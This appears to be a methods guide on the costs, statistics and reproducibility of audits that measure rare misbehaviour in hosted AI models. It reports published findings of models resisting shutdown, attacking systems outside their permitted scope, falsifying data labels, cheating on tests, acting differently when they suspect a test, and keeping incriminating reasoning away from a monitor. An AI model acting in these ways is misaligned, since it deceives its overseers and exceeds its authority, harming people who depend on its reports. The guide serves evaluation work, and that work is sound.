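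These are upper limits, and Anthropic says they are not guaranteed minimums. The maximum output length set in the auditor's script can also reduce the number of runs, because OpenAI counts each request as the larger of that maximum and the request's estimated length. Suppose a run takes ten requests of about 5,000 tokens each. With a maximum output of 8,000 tokens, the run counts as 80,000 tokens, and the Build tier allows 750 runs per hour. With a maximum of 64,000, it counts as 640,000, and the tier allows only 94. But a maximum that is too low can cut off a run before the model acts. Anthropic counts only the output tokens the model produces, so a high maximum doesn't reduce the number of runs there.

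Published limits can change within weeks. In September 2026, OpenAI listed five paid tiers for GPT-6 Astra, and the lowest allowed 500 requests and 500,000 tokens per minute. By late November it listed three, and the lowest tier allowed ten times as many requests and twice as many tokens.

### What a run costs

GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI. The run in the table above therefore costs

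50,000 × $10/1,000,000 + 8,000 × $50/1,000,000 = $0.50 + $0.40 = $0.90

Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 clean runs, which would cost about $270. Excluding 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs and about $2,700, and excluding 0.01% takes nearly 30,000 and about $27,000. These costs don't include the auditor and judge models.

OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra as its top model on 17 November 2026. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports prices of $8 and $40 for the new model, which reduce the cost of the run to $0.72. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the new model produced 22% fewer output tokens than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the reduction were the same in a shutdown test, a run would cost $0.65.

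Thinking can cost more than everything else in a run. Anthropic bills thinking tokens as output even when it does not return the text. On Claude Opus 5, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the example run costs $0.45, and another 20,000 thinking tokens would add $0.50. An auditor can't estimate this cost from the visible transcript, so it helps to make a few pilot runs and read the token counts in the responses.

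Repeated context has an even larger effect. In an agentic test, the model makes a tool call, the auditor's software returns the result, and the model then processes the whole conversation again before its next step. Suppose a run takes 20 requests. The first has 12,000 input tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and e-mails, and each later request is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before. The total is

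20 × 12,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 620,000 input tokens

This run costs $6.60 at GPT-6 Astra's list price if the model also writes 8,000 tokens. The last request contains only 50,000 tokens, so the finished transcript looks like one from the $0.90 run. An auditor who budgets from the length of a transcript would underestimate the cost by a factor of seven.

### Prompt caching

Most of those 620,000 tokens are repeats, and caching makes repeats cheap when a request begins exactly like an earlier one. OpenAI caches prompts by default. On GPT-6 Astra, storing a token costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price. On GPT-6.2 Astra, reading it back costs a twentieth of the normal price.

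In the best case, the provider stores each of the 50,000 distinct tokens in the 20-request run once and reads the other 570,000 from the cache. The run then costs $1.60 on GPT-6 Astra, with $0.63 for storing, $0.57 for reading and $0.40 for output.

| How the auditor runs the test | Cost per run | 2,995 runs | 29,956 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 50,000 input tokens in total | $0.90 | $2,700 | $27,000 |
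| GPT-6 Astra, 20 requests, no caching | $6.60 | $19,800 | $198,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 20 requests, ideal caching | $1.60 | $4,800 | $48,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 20 requests, ideal caching | $1.05 | $3,100 | $31,000 |

Real savings will be somewhat smaller because some requests miss the cache. OpenAI keeps cached text on individual machines, and when traffic is heavy, a request can go to a machine that doesn't have it. The auditor's own software can also cause misses if it writes a run number or the current time at the top of the instructions, because nothing after that point can match an earlier run. Moving the changing part to the end fixes this but also changes the prompt, so the auditor should do it before the first run.

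Caching also raises the number of possible runs on Claude, because Anthropic does not count tokens read from the cache towards the input limit. The Start tier for Opus 5.5 allows about 190 of the 20-request runs an hour without caching and about 2,400 with it.

### Why batches suit some tests and not others

Both companies sell a slower batch service at half price. (A batch here is a file of requests that a customer submits together, not a batch that a GPU processes.) OpenAI's *Batch API* accepts up to 50,000 requests in one file and returns the answers within 24 hours. It has its own rate limits, and OpenAI lists evaluations as a typical use. Anthropic's *Batch processing* accepts up to 100,000 requests, also with a 24-hour limit, and Anthropic says that most batches finish within an hour.

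Batching works well when every request is ready in advance. If the auditor sends one prompt and scores one answer, the $0.90 run costs $0.45. Batching works just as well for resampling a single step from a saved transcript and for judging. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, reading a 50,000-token transcript and writing a 1,000-token verdict costs about $0.28, or $0.14 in a batch. For 2,995 transcripts, the batch saves about $400. The queue limit may be a problem for small customers, since OpenAI's Build tier allows only 3 million queued input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, or 60 such transcripts at a time.

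A run with tools cannot go into one batch because each request contains the result of the previous step. The auditor could advance all 300 runs together, one step per batch, but a 20-step test would then need 20 consecutive batches. That takes 20 hours if each batch takes an hour, and 20 days if each takes 24 hours.

Running requests in batches at half price may not save money, because OpenAI's standard cache entries are only guaranteed to last 30 minutes and the cached text may be gone when the next batch starts. A 20-request run on GPT-6 Astra costs $3.30 at the batch price without caching and $1.60 at full price with caching. The auditor could pay for cache entries that last 12 hours, but storing them costs twice as much. OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists background requests for GPT-6.2 Astra, at 30% off with a two-hour window or 40% off with an eight-hour window, but these have the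 same problem when the wait outlasts the cache.

### Long audits and failed runs

An auditor on Anthropic's Start tier can spend up to $500 a month. On Claude Opus 5, at $0.45 per run, 2,995 runs cost about $1,350, so they would take until the third month to finish. At the rates of change in the previous section, the endpoint has a 7% to 18% chance of changing detectably during each month of waiting. Interleaving the conditions of a comparison also ensures that an auditor who reaches the cap halfway through has roughly equal numbers of runs from each condition.

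A run can fail because of rate limits, an overloaded server, a timeout in the auditor's software or an expired batch. It can also fail because the model reaches its output limit or a safety classifier blocks the request. Many audits drop failed runs and estimate how often a behavior occurs from the rest. This is only safe if the failures are unrelated to what the model was doing.

In a shutdown test they probably do. A model that resists has to look for the script, edit it and perhaps check the result, so its runs are longer and more likely to hit a time or length limit. Let p be the true rate, a the share of positive runs that go missing, and b the share of negative runs that go missing. Then

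measured rate = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

If the true rate is 2%, and half of the positive runs and 4% of the others go missing, the measured rate is 1.05%. That is about half the true value, even though only about 15 of 300 runs are missing.

Random failures do much less harm. If every request has a 0.2% chance of failing permanently, 3.9% of 20-request runs and 7.7% of 40-request runs will go missing. Even if resisting always doubled the length of a run, a true rate of 1% would still be measured as 0.96%.

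Repeating a failed run until one finishes doesn't remove the bias that comes from dropping failures. The replacements come from the same pool of runs that are short enough to finish, so the rate is the same on average. The report then shows 300 complete runs out of 300, and readers cannot see that any failed. Retrying a single request after a rate-limit or overload error does not favour one outcome over another, because the server rejected the request before the model wrote anything. The auditor should therefore save the conversation after every step and resume from the last saved step when a request fails this way.

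### Bounds for missing runs

Suppose the auditor planned 300 runs, 15 went missing, and 3 of the remaining 285 were positive. Dropping the missing runs gives 3/285, or 1.05%. Without any assumption about them, the auditor can still say what the result of all 300 runs could have been:

| Positives among the 15 missing runs | Rate in all 300 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 8 | 3.7% |
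| 15 | 6.0% |

The bounds of 1% and 6% describe only these 300 runs. To include sampling error, the auditor can take the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for 3 positives and the upper limit for 18, which gives 0.2% to 9.3%. Dropping the missing runs would give an interval of 0.2% to 3.0%.

The upper bound is often too pessimistic, since a model that resisted in 1% of the completed runs is unlikely to have resisted in every missing one. But three positives among the 15 would be enough to double the estimate. Reading the partial transcripts usually narrows the range. If five of the missing runs failed after the shutdown time had passed without interference, they count as negative, and the upper bound falls to 13/300, or 4.3%.

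Missing runs especially weaken claims that a behaviour is very rare. Excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 runs if all are clean, but 473 if one goes missing and the auditor counts it as positive to be safe. If 5% of runs go missing and are counted this way, the upper bound will not fall below 5%, however many runs the auditor adds.

A benchmark score far from zero is much less sensitive to missing runs. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Fable would have had to score about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the rest to erase the lead, which is very unlikely. In an audit designed to detect a rate of 1%, a similar share of missing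 runs could reverse the conclusion.

### Blocked requests, suspended accounts and special access

Runs blocked by safety classifiers are the least random of the missing runs. If a filter stops the model while it is writing the command to disable the shutdown script, the blocked runs are mostly attempts to resist, and the true rate of resistance is closer to the upper bound. In a report on what customers experience, a blocked run can count as one in which no shutdown was prevented. But in a report on the model's own tendencies, it has to be treated as missing, or as positive if the partial transcript shows the attempt.

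Auditors can at least identify many of these runs. Anthropic returns the category of a refusal along with the refusal. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes a dashboard, released in June 2026, that groups blocked requests by an identifier the customer sends.

Blocks may become more common in security-related tests. OpenAI introduced stricter cyber safeguards with GPT-6.2 and says they may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). A shutdown test that involves editing system scripts could plausibly trigger these safeguards.

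If a provider suspends the auditor's account, all the remaining runs are lost. The effect on the estimate depends on the reason for the suspension. A billing problem just makes the sample smaller. But suppose the provider's monitoring flags every transcript in which the model resists and suspends the account after the third, at run 150. This has the same effect as the auditor deciding to stop at the third positive, so dividing positives by runs, which gives 3/150 or 2%, overestimates the rate on average. Correcting for this stopping rule gives 2/149, or 1.3%. An auditor who doesn't know the reason for the suspension should report both figures.

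Agreeing on the tests with the provider beforehand may prevent this, but the provider then learns what the audit will look for. OpenAI's Daybreak programme formalises such agreements for security work. Since August 2026 it has had two tiers, each requiring separate approval. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders access to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks like finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds models trained for penetration testing and for confirming that an attack works. OpenAI restricts both tiers to "explicitly authorized engagements", so it is unclear whether an outside group that wants to measure deception or resistance to shutdown would qualify.

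Special access can also change what the auditor measures. Daybreak customers use separately named endpoints, such as "daybreak-blue-latest", and a rate measured there may not hold for the public endpoint if the safeguards differ. An auditor who only needs more runs is better off getting higher limits on the public endpoint. At OpenAI this mostly means buying credit, while Anthropic takes requests for higher limits through its console and has a "Custom" tier with no monthly cap.

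## What published deception and self-preservation rates support

A published rate can support the claim that a behaviour occurs, that one model shows it more often than another, or that it is rarer than some limit. Few tests support all three claims. Many reports also leave out the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, is unusually helpful because it gives run counts for several tests, including two that outside groups ran.

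### The tests and their intervals

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation. Previous attempts at each challenge had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs.

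Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare.

OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past use and had each model write the next turn, much as Williams and colleagues did with chats. A monitor model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's.

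AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how often models broke the rules of cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs. In a separate exercise with live internet access, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, and agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

| Test | Positives / runs | Rate | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
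|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope attacks, Astra, internet not mentioned | 60 / 499 | 12.0% | 9.3% to 15.2% |
| The same, internet ruled out | 2 / 500 | 0.4% | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| False labels, Sol | 36 / 100 | 36% | 27% to 46% |
| False labels, Astra | 17 / 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| The same, harms explained | 0 / 20,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.018% |
| Serious coding flags, Sol | 73 / 54,218 | 0.135% | 0.106% to 0.169% |
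| Serious coding flags, Astra | 34 / 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.043% to 0.088% |
| Cheating in cyber tests, GPT-5.4 | 67 / 475 | 14.1% | 11.1% to 17.6% |
| Unsanctioned actions, seven models | 10 / 122 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

OpenAI gives the counts for Astra and Sol without intervals, so the intervals here are calculated from those counts. They assume independent runs and apply only to the scenarios tested. OpenAI also doesn't say how many different challenges AISI's 499 runs covered, which limits what the runs can show about hacking challenges in general. The coding test, by contrast, used tens of thousands of tasks, with one turn per model on each.

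OpenAI states the reasoning effort for some of its own tests, but it gives no temperature or seed for any test in the table. The omission matters less than it once would have, because customers can't change Astra's temperature.

An ordinary customer could not repeat most of this work. AISI tested Astra before its release, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off, and could read its raw reasoning. Apollo tested for three days, with high-throughput access and visible reasoning for two of them.

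### Evidence that a behaviour occurs

One genuine case is enough to show that a model can behave in a certain way, so most of the problems with hosted models don't undermine this claim. It requires correct scoring, but not a representative set of prompts or a narrow interval. If AISI's monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, GPT-5.4 would have about five false positives in 475 runs, far fewer than the 67 reported. All five models that AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and AISI considers its rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

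A count of two is less reliable, since a scorer that wrongly flagged one run in 250 would produce it even if the behavior never occurred. But a person can check the count by reading both transcripts in an afternoon.

The best-known evidence on self-preservation comes from Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit. The models they tested worked through a series of questions and learned partway that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. This rule requires no judgement about the model's intentions, which removes one source of error. But a failed attempt to resist scores 0, so the rule measures something narrower than the running example, which counts any attempt.

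*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. It distinguishes this from two stronger claims: that future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, and that they will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments provide direct evidence only about current systems. The paper adds that most of the results for twelve of the models could be evidence against widespread resistance.

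Nearly all of these cases come from simulations, and a model may behave differently if it notices that it is in one. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that AISI's environment was simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence about real systems. But OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting. A model that attacks only when it believes its environment is simulated could therefore still attack a real system.

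AISI's exercise with live internet access avoids this objection, because the agents' actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. This shows that both models can take unsanctioned actions outside a simulation, but there were too few runs to rule out such actions by the other five models. If AISI divided its 122 runs evenly, each model had about 17, and a model with no unsanctioned actions in 17 runs could still have a rate of up to 16%. The 19 actions occurred in only 10 runs, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

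### Whether one model is worse than another

OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Its own tests and Apollo's agree, but one of AISI's points the other way.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| False data labels (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Attacks on planted services outside the task (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Misaligned outcomes in office tasks (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 3.4% |
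| The same, with a policy on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in coding tasks (OpenAI) | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed supply-chain attacks (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The ratio between Sol's and Astra's rates varies by test, so no single factor describes how much safer Astra is. Sol's rate is about 200 times Astra's in Apollo's test and about twice Astra's in the coding tasks. In AISI's test of supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people rely on, Astra's rate is almost five times Sol's. Even within one set of office tasks, adding a policy to the prompt cuts the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's from 5.5 to 2.7, almost entirely because Sol's rate falls.

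Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the source for the last row, gives percentages without run counts. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that produces both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The intervals would then be 17% to 44% and 1% to 17%, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.006). Astra's rate is therefore probably higher than Sol's even with so few runs, provided the runs were independent.

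The difference is harder to interpret. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked, so it never received that reply. The reply may therefore explain part of Astra's higher rate. AISI could check this by rerunning the test with an automated reply that refuses permission. Without that test, the result supports the claim that Astra attacked more often in this simulation, but not the broader claim that it is more willing to exceed its authority.

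The coding comparison has the best design because both models received the same tasks, drawn from real use, and there were enough tasks to measure rates below 0.2%. If the flags are independent, Astra's rate is an estimated 53% lower than Sol's, with a range of 29% to 70%, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The monitor is a bigger worry because it judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models could misbehave equally often and still produce 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. OpenAI does not claim that the gap in detection is this large, but a reader could not tell from the counts whether it is.

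The Decoder reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If every model had 475 runs, the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance (p of about 0.2). The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance (p of about 0.002), but repeated runs of the same tasks could weaken that evidence, and a design effect of 2.5 would make the difference statistically insignificant. AISI sees no clear trend of cheating rising or falling with capability.

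Rankings from Petri, another open-source tool that uses an auditor model and a judge model, are even harder to assess. Anthropic applied it to 14 models at launch, using 111 short scenario instructions called seeds (*Petri*, 2025). Holguin (2025), in *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest rates of problematic behaviour, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 were more deceptive.

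Anthropic says the judge's scores run from 0.0 to 1.0 on several scales, so there is no count of positives to put into a binomial formula. Converting the scores into yes-or-no results gives a rough idea of the precision. With one conversation per seed, a comparison using 111 seeds has an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that misbehaves in 10% of conversations from one that misbehaves in 24%. Such a ranking may well separate the top models from the bottom ones, but it probably doesn't order neighbouring models reliably. Holguin notes that Anthropic called the results preliminary.

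### Whether a rate is below some limit

Only Apollo's result here comes close to the standard in the earlier section on rare behaviours. On the data-labelling task, 17 positives in 10,000 runs exclude any rate above 0.27%. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, as it did Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification, and it could not have told a rate of 0.17% from one of 2%.

The 20,000 control runs also help check the scoring. If the scorer sometimes mistook correct labels for false ones, it should have done so in the control runs too. It flagged none of them, so its false-positive rate is probably below 0.015%, which would explain at most one or two of the 17 cases. This assumes that Apollo scored both sets in the same way and that honest transcripts in the two sets look alike.

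Apollo nevertheless warns that its low rates are not substantial evidence about whether the model is aligned. Its testing window was short, and Astra often said in its reasoning that it was being tested, in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. If the same share held for the labelling task, the rate of falsified labels in runs where Astra didn't mention a test would be at most about 0.34%, which is still low, even if all 17 cases came from those runs. The larger risk is that a model suspects a test without writing it down, and more runs would not reduce that risk.

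Several of OpenAI's own tests found rates of zero, but the text doesn't give run counts for them. In one test, the most difficult hacking problems came with a vulnerable service planted outside the assigned task. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. Without a run count, the rule of three can't give an upper limit on Astra's attack rate.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases in the same test. A single case can only round to 0.2% if there were at least 400 runs. If the count of zero attacks comes from the same runs, the one-sided upper limit on Astra's attack rate is about 0.75%. OpenAI makes clear that even this limit would cover very little, because the test involves just two planted services during unusually difficult problems.

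The largest number in these reports, 9.2 million, is the easiest to misread. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its transcripts for others. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed them and found the four known incidents but no others of similar or greater severity. Dividing 4 by 9.2 million gives 0.4 incidents per million flagged transcripts, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.1.

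That figure is a poor guide to how Claude behaves when it has the opportunity. All four incidents happened in tests from one outside partner, which had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access when a configuration error had in fact connected it. Most of the 9.2 million transcripts presumably involved no such error. The relevant rate is incidents per run with the error, and the number of those runs could be hundreds or thousands of times smaller than 9.2 million. The reviewer also found all four known cases, but that is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 40% to 100%, so it might have missed incidents that nobody knew about.

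### High rates from few scenarios, near-zero rates from many runs

AISI's two conditions show that the wording of the instructions can change a measured rate far more than sampling error does. Sampling error on the 12% figure is about three percentage points in either direction. Rewriting the instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30, and the reduction is at least eightfold even after allowing for chance. A second auditor who wrote slightly different instructions could therefore get 1% or 12% from the same model, and the number of runs would not explain the difference.

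An auditor needs only about 64 runs per condition to distinguish a 12% failure rate from a 0.4% one. AISI made about 500 runs per condition, far more than it needed to show that the wording matters. Spreading those runs over eight wordings, with 60 runs each, would have shown which instructions work. The extra runs did let AISI see that the clearer instructions failed twice. With only 64 runs, it would have seen no failures about three quarters of the time.

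The number of challenges also affects the width of the interval. If the 499 runs came from 10 challenges and the intraclass correlation were 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 32 independent runs, and the interval for hacking challenges of this kind would widen from 9–15% to about 5–28%.

Apollo's near-zero rates require more runs to compare. Explaining the harms lowered the falsification rate at least tenfold, from 0.17% to below 0.015%, so the prompt matters here too. But telling those two rates apart takes roughly 6,000 runs per condition. With 300 runs per condition, Apollo would most likely have seen no falsification in either and concluded that the explanation made no difference.

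AISI has released a tool, *optstop*, which, according to AISI, keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. As with Ortin's stopping rule, a run of zeros can end a test of a rare behaviour early.

Rates near 100% take few runs to establish. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, reports the newest of these tests, in which models try to break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The test measures ability, not willingness to deceive, but the same statistics apply. The lower confidence limits on the success rates are 74% and 72%, or 62% for GPT-6 Astra if its one interrupted run counts as a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A dozen runs are enough to show that the newer models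 can do something Sol could not do under the same conditions, but not that one Astra model is more reliable than the other. At a median of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 runs would cost about $50,000.

### Repeats of the same scenario

AISI's supply-chain test is the closest thing to a repeat, because two sets of figures exist for Astra. OpenAI's system card gives 12.0% when the instructions don't mention the internet, and Help Net Security, reporting on AISI's post of 28 September, gives 29.2%. Even if the higher figure came from only 48 runs, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance between two samples with the same underlying rate.

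Neither account explains the difference. AISI may have changed the set of challenges, the version of the model or the definition of an attack between the two. Both accounts support the claim that the behaviour occurs and that explicit instructions make it much rarer, since Help Net Security also describes Astra attacking only occasionally once AISI had limited the scope to listed local systems. But they give two different rates for how often Astra attacks, and the interval around each excludes the other if the second came from 48 runs or more.

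The test grew out of real incidents in which models attacked open-source software, and AISI's live exercise points to the same cause. The prompt named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not. But according to OpenAI, it did not explain how they could use the open internet, and AISI identified this as a possible contributing factor. The simulation then varied that instruction, which had a thirtyfold effect. This is good support for the explanation, although the wording experiment used Astra, while Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in the live exercise.

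Petri has changed since launch but kept its name. Anthropic rewrote some of its scenarios to be more plausible and added a classifier that checks for realism. In tests on 10 models, with two auditor models and three judges, both changes made the models less likely to recognise a test. The default set has grown from 111 seeds at launch to more than 170, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. If a new model scores lower on today's Petri than an old model did in October 2025, the difference could come from the model, the scenarios or the judge. Using several auditor and judge models partly addresses this, because a ranking that holds for all of them is unlikely to be a quirk of one.

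OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests within three weeks of publishing Astra's system card, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. A later model's score should be compared with those results, not the figures in the main text. The next version of Zero Energy will also differ. A configuration error placed the models further inside the network than AISI intended, and AISI plans to test separate starting points inside and outside it. If a future model succeeds less often from outside, that will be little evidence that it is weaker than Astra.

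## What it takes to reproduce an audit

People use "reproducible" to mean at least three things: a second auditor gets the same text from the same request, reaches the same verdict on a saved transcript, or measures a compatible rate in fresh runs. A hosted model with a fixed temperature and no seed rules out the first but not the other two.

| Standard | What the second auditor needs | Possible with a fixed temperature and no seed? |
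|---|---|---|
| Same text | Identical token probabilities and random numbers | No, except by luck in very short answers |
| Same verdict | The saved transcript and the scoring rule | Yes, even after the provider retires the model |
| Compatible rate | The full test and a working endpoint | Yes, while the provider still serves the model |

Only fresh runs can check a rate, because regenerating the first auditor's transcripts would just repeat any luck in the original count.

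Rescoring saved transcripts checks the judge, but the raw agreement rate is misleading when positives are rare. Suppose two judge models each flag 3 of 300 transcripts, with no overlap. They agree on 294 transcripts, or 98%, but disagree on every transcript that either one flagged. An auditor should report how many of the first judge's flagged transcripts the second judge also flags.

### How often honest audits disagree

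Suppose the true rate is 1% and two auditors make 100 runs each. An audit of that size sees no positives with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%. The chance that one auditor sees the behaviour and the other does not is

2 × 0.366 × 0.634 = 46%

In 40% of cases, both auditors would see the model resist shutdown, and in 13% neither would. In the other 47%, one auditor would report that the model resists shutdown and the other would report being unable to confirm it, even though neither made a mistake and the model did not change.

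| Runs in each audit | One sees the behaviour, the other doesn't | One measured rate is at least double the other |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 67% |
| 300 | 9% | 53% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 17% |

The last column includes pairs in which one of the rates is zero. With 300 runs, the two auditors will usually agree that the behaviour occurs, but the rates they report will still differ by a factor of two or more about half the time.

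Chance is as likely to make the second rate higher as lower. If replications keep coming out lower, a likely reason is that the original auditor chose which result to publish. Suppose an auditor tries 20 wordings of the shutdown e-mail, with 100 runs each, and publishes the one with the most positives. If every wording has a true rate of 1%, the published rate will average 3.2%, and a fresh audit of the same wording will average 1%.

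Auditors can avoid this by choosing the wording first and then making new runs for the published figure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar advice for capability tests, and describes reporting results on the tuning data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It is joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

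### Testing two results for compatibility

If two audits of equal size have the same true rate, each positive is equally likely to occur in either. Suppose one auditor finds 3 positives in 300 runs and the other finds none in 300. The chance that all three positives fall in the same audit is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the results are easily compatible with a shared rate. With unequal audits of n1 and n2 runs, each positive falls in the first with probability n1/(n1 + n2). Fisher's exact test, which most statistical software includes, does this calculation precisely.

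If two audits each use 300 runs and one finds no positives, their results differ significantly at the 5% level only if the other finds at least 6. If the first audit finds 1 positive, the other must find at least 8 for the difference to be significant, and if the first finds 3, the other must find at least 12.

Two popular shortcuts are less reliable. One is to check whether the confidence intervals overlap. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department, uses overlap to warn against ranking a model that scores 83 out of 100 above or below one that scores 87. The warning is right for those scores, but intervals can overlap even when two results conflict. The Wilson intervals for 3 in 300 (0.3% to 2.9%) and 12 in 300 (2.3% to 6.9%) overlap, yet Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The other shortcut is to check whether the new estimate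 falls inside the old 95% interval. The new estimate has sampling error too, so even with no real difference, an equally large audit's estimate falls inside only about 83% of the time, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

An interval for the difference is more informative than a test alone. One standard method builds it from the two Wilson intervals. If the measured rates are p1 and p2, with intervals from L1 to U1 and from L2 to U2, the limits are

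lower = (p1 − p2) − √((p1 − L1)² + (U2 − p2)²)

upper = (p1 − p2) + √((U1 − p1)² + (p2 − L2)²)

If one audit finds 3 positives in 300 runs and another finds none in 300, the difference between their rates could be anywhere from −0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Ortin recommends a bootstrap interval for the difference between independent samples, which would run from 0 to 2.3 points here. That interval is too narrow because the bootstrap treats the rate in the audit with no positives as exactly zero.

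Two audits can give compatible results even if the underlying rates differ. To claim that the rates are practically the same, an auditor has to choose a margin beforehand and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it. For a margin of one percentage point and rates near 1%, this takes at least 760 runs per audit, even if both auditors measure exactly 1%.

When audits run identical tests and get compatible results, pooling the results is usually better than arguing over which is right. Three positives in 600 pooled runs give a rate of 0.5%, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.1% to 1.5%, about half as wide as the interval from the first audit alone.

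All of this assumes that the runs are independent. If each audit had a design effect of 2, perhaps because each auditor made all the runs in one afternoon, the p-value for 3 against 12 positives would rise from 0.03 to roughly 0.1.

If two results conflict, the auditors can look for the cause by scoring each other's transcripts. If both judges find about 1% in one set and 4% in the other, the tested model behaved differently in the two audits. If one judge finds about 1% in both sets and the other finds about 4% in both, the difference comes from the scoring.

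### What a report must record

A second auditor can repeat a test only if the first auditor described it completely. For a hosted model, this means recording both what the auditor requested and what the endpoint did.

| What to record | Why a second auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Model name as sent and as returned, provider or intermediary, and time of every run | To tell whether both audits reached the same model, and to split the runs if the endpoint changed |
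| Effort level and thinking setting | Defaults differ between models |
| Parameters sent, with evidence that the endpoint accepted them | Some endpoints ignore a temperature or seed without an error |
| Full text of prompts, tool descriptions and simulated replies, with the version of the test code | Small changes in wording can move a rate a great deal |
| All transcripts, with token counts and stop reasons | To rescore the runs and find any that ended early |
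| The judge's name, instructions and complete output | To separate a change in scoring from a change in behaviour |
| Every failed or excluded run, with the reason | Failures may be more common among positive runs |
| The planned number of runs and the stopping rule | The same counts give different intervals under different rules |

Auditors should keep this material in their own files. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI will shut down its dashboard for running evaluations and its stored prompts, which developers call by identifier. If a report gives only a stored prompt's identifier, a second auditor won't be able to use it to retrieve the prompt after that date.

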